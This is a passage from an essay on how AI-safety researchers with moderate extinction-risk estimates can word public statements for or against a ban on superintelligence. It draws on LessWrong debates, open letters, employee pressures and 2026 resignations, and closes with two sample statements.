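One commenter under the 19 September post stated this position in two sentences. They supported a ban and didn't have a very high P(doom), but didn't think it had to be "very high to be Too High". A listener who hears the whole statement will understand the position, but a campaigner may quote only the support for a ban, and an opponent of regulation may quote only the P(doom) estimate.

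People can also hedge this kind of support until little is left. Another commenter supported a "magically enforced" ban on AGI lasting ten years or more, but found it hard to imagine what kind of governments could enforce one. They also supported a slowdown under a good government. A politician could learn from this that the commenter is worried, but not which bill they would back.

A September 2025 declaration of support for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* shows how hard it is to write one text for both moderates and people who are nearly certain. Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, posted it on LessWrong under a heading that said the site's members support the book. He wanted to make it obvious to members and outsiders that many members, perhaps most, supported it.

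His first version described the book's thesis as a "terrifyingly high (15%+)" chance that superintelligence built in the next decade or two would soon kill everyone. Many moderates could have agreed with that. One commenter called it an absurd description of the thesis, which is much stronger, and asked why he had picked 15 percent rather than 80 or 95. The same commenter put the chance of an AI takeover at 45 percent and the chance that a takeover would cause extinction at 30 percent, or about 13.5 percent combined, and was undecided about the declaration.

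Shapira then replaced his description with the book's own wording and asked people to agree that it was "likely, or at least all-too-plausibly right". Another reader objected that they couldn't tell whether they agreed without knowing what probability "all-too-plausibly" implied. Shapira replied that anyone unsure could leave themselves out. His first version had misdescribed the book, but the new wording left outsiders unable to tell whether a supporter meant a probability of 15 percent or 95 percent.

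The longest argument was about the word "support". A commenter asked how a book could need help, and compared the question to asking whether someone is pro-Israel or pro-Palestine, which concerns neither a factual claim nor a specific policy. They suggested "agree" instead. Shapira said "support" was only shorthand for the longer statement below it, and offered alternatives such as "I largely agree" or "I agree" with an asterisk and a personal footnote.

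The commenter also feared that members would sign because they saw how many others had, and that the growing total would persuade still more people. The commenter would have preferred a survey in which members reacted to claims quoted from the book, possibly with probabilities. They later clarified that they saw the political value of a declaration of support and objected only to holding one on LessWrong, which they valued as a place to think.

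The commenter was right that "support" is ambiguous. A researcher who supports a book could agree with its thesis, like its proposals, or just want more people to read it, as Shlegeris did. Someone who backs a ban but rejects the book's prediction should say specifically that they support the ban. The proposed survey would also have produced better evidence, since readers could have seen how many members accepted each claim.

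### Writing a weaker statement

In his review *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, Shlegeris stated his own, weaker position when he demanded "an extremely low probability of extinction" from AI developers. He asserted nothing he didn't believe, and readers could also see that he favoured relatively incremental measures over the book's proposals.

Shlegeris's demand is less moderate than it looks, because he also thought the companies were not on track to justified confidence that powerful AI is safe. If he is right, a regulator who strictly enforced the demand would have to stop them from building it, which would be a ban with a different condition for lifting it. He seemed aware of the tension. He told a commenter that a world whose typical person shared his beliefs would handle AI risk extremely differently, but that he didn't know whether "pause now" described what it would do. A researcher who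 borrows his wording should decide whether they would accept a ban on these terms, and should say roughly what they mean by "extremely low", since one in a thousand would call for very different evidence than one in a million.

The main drawback of a personal statement is that other people can't easily count it. Bagiński and Buteau told potential signers that their favourite wording was probably unique to them or shared by a small group. They argued that a researcher might have to write a bestseller and appear on many podcasts to make the public aware of it.

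One critic said that Bagiński and Buteau had caused this problem themselves by drafting a statement and then asking researchers to sign it. The critic advised them to first ask the researchers they most wanted what a statement must contain or leave out for them to sign it, and then to write a text that already had support. The critic thought the Center for AI Safety had probably worked this way in 2023. Another reader said that scientific bodies write their position statements like this, revising until no signatory has a major objection. Someone who had been privately circulating the October statement praised the advice and said that its organisers had also secured some of their major signers first. Bagiński and Buteau did have a reason to resist late changes, since each one would mean checking again with everybody who had already signed.

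Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the July 2026 statement, but it called for preparations to slow AI rather than for a slowdown, and it did not describe the full danger of extinction. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz credited the statement's success to this careful wording, including the use of "pace" instead of "pause".

Soares thought the text was "softpedaling" and, according to Mowshowitz, objected to its opening line, which says that AI could create a dramatically better future but that this isn't guaranteed. Soares compared it to engineers who disagree about whether a bridge has a 2 to 20 percent chance of collapse or one above 90 percent, and begin their joint statement by praising the commute. He suspected that "emerging risks" let readers think of escaped test models while signers thought of human extinction. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was deliberately ambiguous,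 but thought that was the right choice.

Readers couldn't infer support for a ban from it. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Fortune (2026) that many signers he had spoken to did not want a pause. A moderate who wants one would therefore have to say so separately.

Someone who signs a strong demand can still sign a weaker one later. Hinton and Bengio signed the October statement, and a year later they joined 400 scientists in calling for an international AI regulator (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

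### Abstaining with reasons

Bagiński and Buteau collected the reasons people gave for refusing to sign although they agreed with a ban, and answered each one. Their replies are more convincing for some of these people than for others.

| Reason for refusing | Their reply | How well the reply works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I already say this in public | A signature greatly extends the reach of an existing public position | Well, if the text matches what the researcher says |
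| Policy is outside my expertise | Policymakers say they need clear signals from experts before making difficult decisions | Partly; a scientist can judge the danger without knowing how a ban would work |
| I'm not really an expert | State the role you have held and let readers judge | Well |
| Safety researchers have limited political capital | Their arguments are very strong, and silence leaves the public to people who spread confusion | Poorly; a strong argument doesn't guarantee sympathetic coverage |
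| We should wait for a catastrophe | People can make use of a crisis only if they have prepared for it | Well, but signing is only one way to prepare |
| Superintelligence is too valuable for anyone to give up | People have already passed up human cloning, although it could have had enormous strategic value | Weakly; companies had far less money invested in cloning |

They also proposed that researchers ask themselves whether they would want their names removed if someone compiled a list of ban supporters from public remarks. Someone who would leave their name on the list has little reason not to sign, and someone who would want a footnote beside it should probably sign with caveats.

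Bagiński and Buteau wrote their replies for people who already wanted a ban, so the replies don't help a researcher who accepts a 20 percent risk and expects a ban to make things worse. Both writers agreed that people should not sign a statement that fails to capture their views, even if they strongly agree with its core.

A researcher who abstains can face social disapproval. When Bagiński and Buteau urged readers to distrust company staff who kept quiet, one commenter called it a threat by proxy. The writers replied that they had never wanted to force anyone to say something they didn't believe, and compared the norm to the dirty looks people get for taking all the pizza at a conference. The commenter said it would still have been a threat to anybody who cared about their respect. Another predicted that if such a norm took hold, peer pressure to make extreme statements would become common.

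Campaigners should also worry about pressure to sign. Politicians learn something from a signature because the signer could have refused. If colleagues distrust everyone who refuses, some people will sign to protect themselves, and the list will be weaker evidence of what experts think.

An explanation for not signing is most useful when the researcher publishes it where people will look for their name. The OpenAI employee who refused to sign the October statement, for example, explained why under Tegmark's post.

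### Employees of AI companies

Company researchers face the same choices with their jobs and influence at stake. Buteau described private conversations with friends who wouldn't say publicly that they would prefer an international agreement to stop the race. In his anonymised version, the friend accepts that asking for rules that bind every company is more loyal than asking one company to hold back alone, but expects to lose face with colleagues and perhaps get fired.

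Other accounts vary. Tegmark reported that someone at a top company would have signed the October statement if he hadn't feared the effect on his career. The OpenAI employee who refused to sign it expected no harm to colleagues who signed, and knew of no pushback against those who had signed a petition supporting SB 1047. An Anthropic employee who supported a moratorium said they regularly told colleagues so and that it hadn't hurt them socially, but they wouldn't expect the same at other companies. These are impressions from a few people, and the consequences probably differ between companies.

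Some employees gave the 19 September post weaker support than it requested. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that racing to build superintelligence before people know how to make it safe seemed really bad, and that he wished everyone could coordinate not to. Nanda thought this was much milder than asking for a ban, since someone who opposed any government ban could agree with it. One reader replied that the context made Gao's meaning clear. Another colleague opposed both a ban and a pause, but thought OpenAI staff should feel free to speak as Gao had.

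In the longest exchange, Nanda expected that publicly calling for a ban would be pointless or reduce his influence. Soares answered that officials notice when company staff who admit the risk is great don't ask governments to shut everyone down.

Nanda doubted that a handful of researchers could change officials' minds when Hinton had already spoken out and the chief executives had not. He said he would be shocked if more than 50 employees, out of thousands, could be persuaded to ask for a shutdown. Soares thought that even 12 respected people speaking up inside one company would make the idea easier for their colleagues to discuss, and eventually for the company's leaders to say aloud. Nanda was more sympathetic to that aim but recommended other methods, such as writing an internal memo or sharing frightening examples of AI behaviour in popular company channels. Soares agreed that these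 were probably better for researchers without a public profile.

They disagreed most about interviews. Nanda explained that large companies let only employees they trust to be careful talk to journalists or go on podcasts, and that communications staff often insist on the right to edit a podcast. He expected that an employee who called the race insane would lose permission for further interviews, but wouldn't be fired unless they repeatedly ignored instructions. He conceded that viewers who assumed he was speaking his whole mind in his own interviews might draw false conclusions, but thought this was an acceptable tradeoff.

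Soares suggested that researchers briefly mention, before or after the technical discussion, that the situation is ridiculous and stopping would be better. If a company punished even that, he thought they should consider resigning and giving the punishment as their reason. Nanda replied that a bad media policy wouldn't prove his work inside the company was useless, because the staff who manage publicity don't make the safety decisions he hopes to influence. His main fear was that senior managers would see safety researchers as "radical troublemakers".

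A former employee of OpenAI and Google DeepMind said they used to agree with Nanda but now agreed with Soares. At OpenAI they had felt "a vague miasma of fear" about speaking publicly, though in hindsight they often couldn't identify anything concrete to fear. They argued that people who worry about bad publicity are mostly watching one another, so a few who speak honestly can have a large effect, and cited how quickly attitudes in Washington changed after ChatGPT. Another commenter objected that those attitudes changed because people saw what AI could do, which isn't evidence that a few brave individuals can have such an effect.

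Events in 2026 support parts of both positions. Far more than 50 employees signed the July statement, but they asked for much less than a shutdown. Nanda signed too, and commented that having the option to change pace was obviously good. Dean Ball, who had criticised the October statement and had since joined OpenAI, also signed. According to figures Mowshowitz reproduced, the signers made up about 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. These differences could reflect different consequences of speaking out, different beliefs, or more recruiting by the organisers at Anthropic.

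Gao was still working at OpenAI when he commented on the July statement, and he was blunter than in his earlier comment: "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

### The departures of 2026

Soares guessed in 2025 that a researcher could call for a stop and keep working at Anthropic, because Evan Hubinger apparently could. In September 2026 Hubinger publicly agreed with Jacob Coxon's resignation post while still leading alignment science there, as did Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reported that Marks said he was posting in a personal capacity and wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Neither man had to resign to say this. It is harder for outsiders to see whether they lost influence inside the company, as Nanda feared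 could happen.

Coxon had spent three years on training research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and had signed the July statement about six weeks before he left. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces his post, in which he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first". He asked researchers at AI companies whether they should keep their heads down or "take this moment to call for different conditions".

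Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team shortly before Coxon resigned, to join METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. He had planned to explain his decision later, but in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he wrote that Coxon's resignation had made him want to say more now. He warned that humanity may not survive the arrival of AI agents smarter than any person, and that competition pushes every leading company to invest too little in safety. He thought Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face partly through luck. Benton's case is a small example of what campaigners mean by common knowledge, since one person's public statement led another to speak sooner.

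On 8 October, Bengio (2026) addressed *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He admitted that he had once fallen into "motivated reasoning". To go on with work he loved, he had told himself that catastrophic risks were remote and that others would find solutions in time.

His confession should caution anyone who concludes that they can do the most good by staying in a well-paid job and saying little. Bagiński and Buteau had advised people to ask themselves, before joining a company, how surprised they would be to find later that they had got along comfortably and pushed less than they intended. But his confession doesn't show that everyone should leave. Resigning makes a researcher's warnings more credible because the researcher gives up a job, but it can't be repeated and it ends any influence they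 had inside the company.

Moderates also have a particular reason to hesitate before resigning, since journalists may treat a resignation as a sign that the person expects disaster. Someone who puts the risk at 20 percent and resigns should give that number in the announcement. Speaking publicly without resigning has become easier as senior people do it. Nolan reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, favoured voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules that might require every company to do so.

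### Wording for a researcher at 20 percent

A researcher who puts the risk at 20 percent and favours a ban could write:

> I want governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public accepts it. If governments carry on as they are, I think there is about a 20 percent chance that AI causes human extinction this century, which is far too high to accept even though I expect us to survive. I would not support a ban on the AI systems people use today. Some people who share this demand think disaster is nearly certain, and I don't. I am speaking for myself, not for my employer.

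The demand comes first because readers may see nothing else. Buteau said a policymaker had told him that the 2023 extinction statement, which contained no demand, could be read as scientists asking for more funding. The conditions for ending the ban match those in the October statement, so a researcher who signs that statement can publish this text as a caveat. A researcher who rejects the condition about public acceptance should cut it from this text and reconsider signing the October statement.

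The phrase "if governments carry on as they are" makes the estimate's assumption clear. One OpenAI employee who called the risk tiny stressed that the figure already included humanity's efforts to prevent a disaster. Someone who expects those efforts to succeed could give a low number and still think stopping them would be terrible. The sentence also specifies the event and the period, because "doom" alone could mean many things.

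The phrases "far too high to accept" and "I expect us to survive" belong in the same sentence. A journalist who quoted only the second would make the researcher sound relaxed, and one who quoted only the 20 percent estimate would leave readers to decide whether that was large or small. Researchers can check a statement by reading each sentence as if it were the only one a newspaper would quote.

The limit on today's systems distinguishes the demand from laws such as the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, whose list of precursor traits might cover AI already in use. The next sentence corrects the assumption that all supporters of a ban are nearly certain of disaster, without accusing anyone who holds that view of bad faith. The last sentence is for company employees, and others can leave it out.

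A researcher with the same estimate who opposes a ban could write:

> AI companies are taking an unacceptable risk with everyone's lives. I think AI has about a 20 percent chance of causing human extinction this century if governments carry on as they are. I share the worry behind the call to prohibit superintelligence, but I haven't signed it because I expect a ban adopted now to push development into secret projects. Governments should require outside tests of the most powerful systems and build the means to slow every developer down at once. I would support a ban if the United States and China agreed to inspect each other's largest AI data centres.

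This version opens with the danger because readers may assume that critics of a ban see no problem, as Bensinger did with MacAskill. It gives the same risk estimate as the first text, so readers who compare them can see that the two researchers disagree about the ban, not the risk.

The third sentence joins the refusal to the worry, so that nobody can quote the refusal alone. The reason it gives is only an example, and a researcher who instead fears a permanent ban, or the deaths that a delay would cause, should say so. Giving someone else's objection would mislead readers as much as giving someone else's probability.

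The fourth sentence is a request that an official can act on. The researcher asks for outside tests rather than Shlegeris's standard of proof that the risk is extremely low, because a government that demanded such proof today might have to halt the most advanced work, and the researcher opposes a halt.

In the last sentence, the researcher says what would change their mind. This addresses the fear of secret projects and lets other people check later whether the researcher meant it. If the two governments agreed to inspections and the researcher still refused to sign, colleagues could reasonably ask for the real reason.
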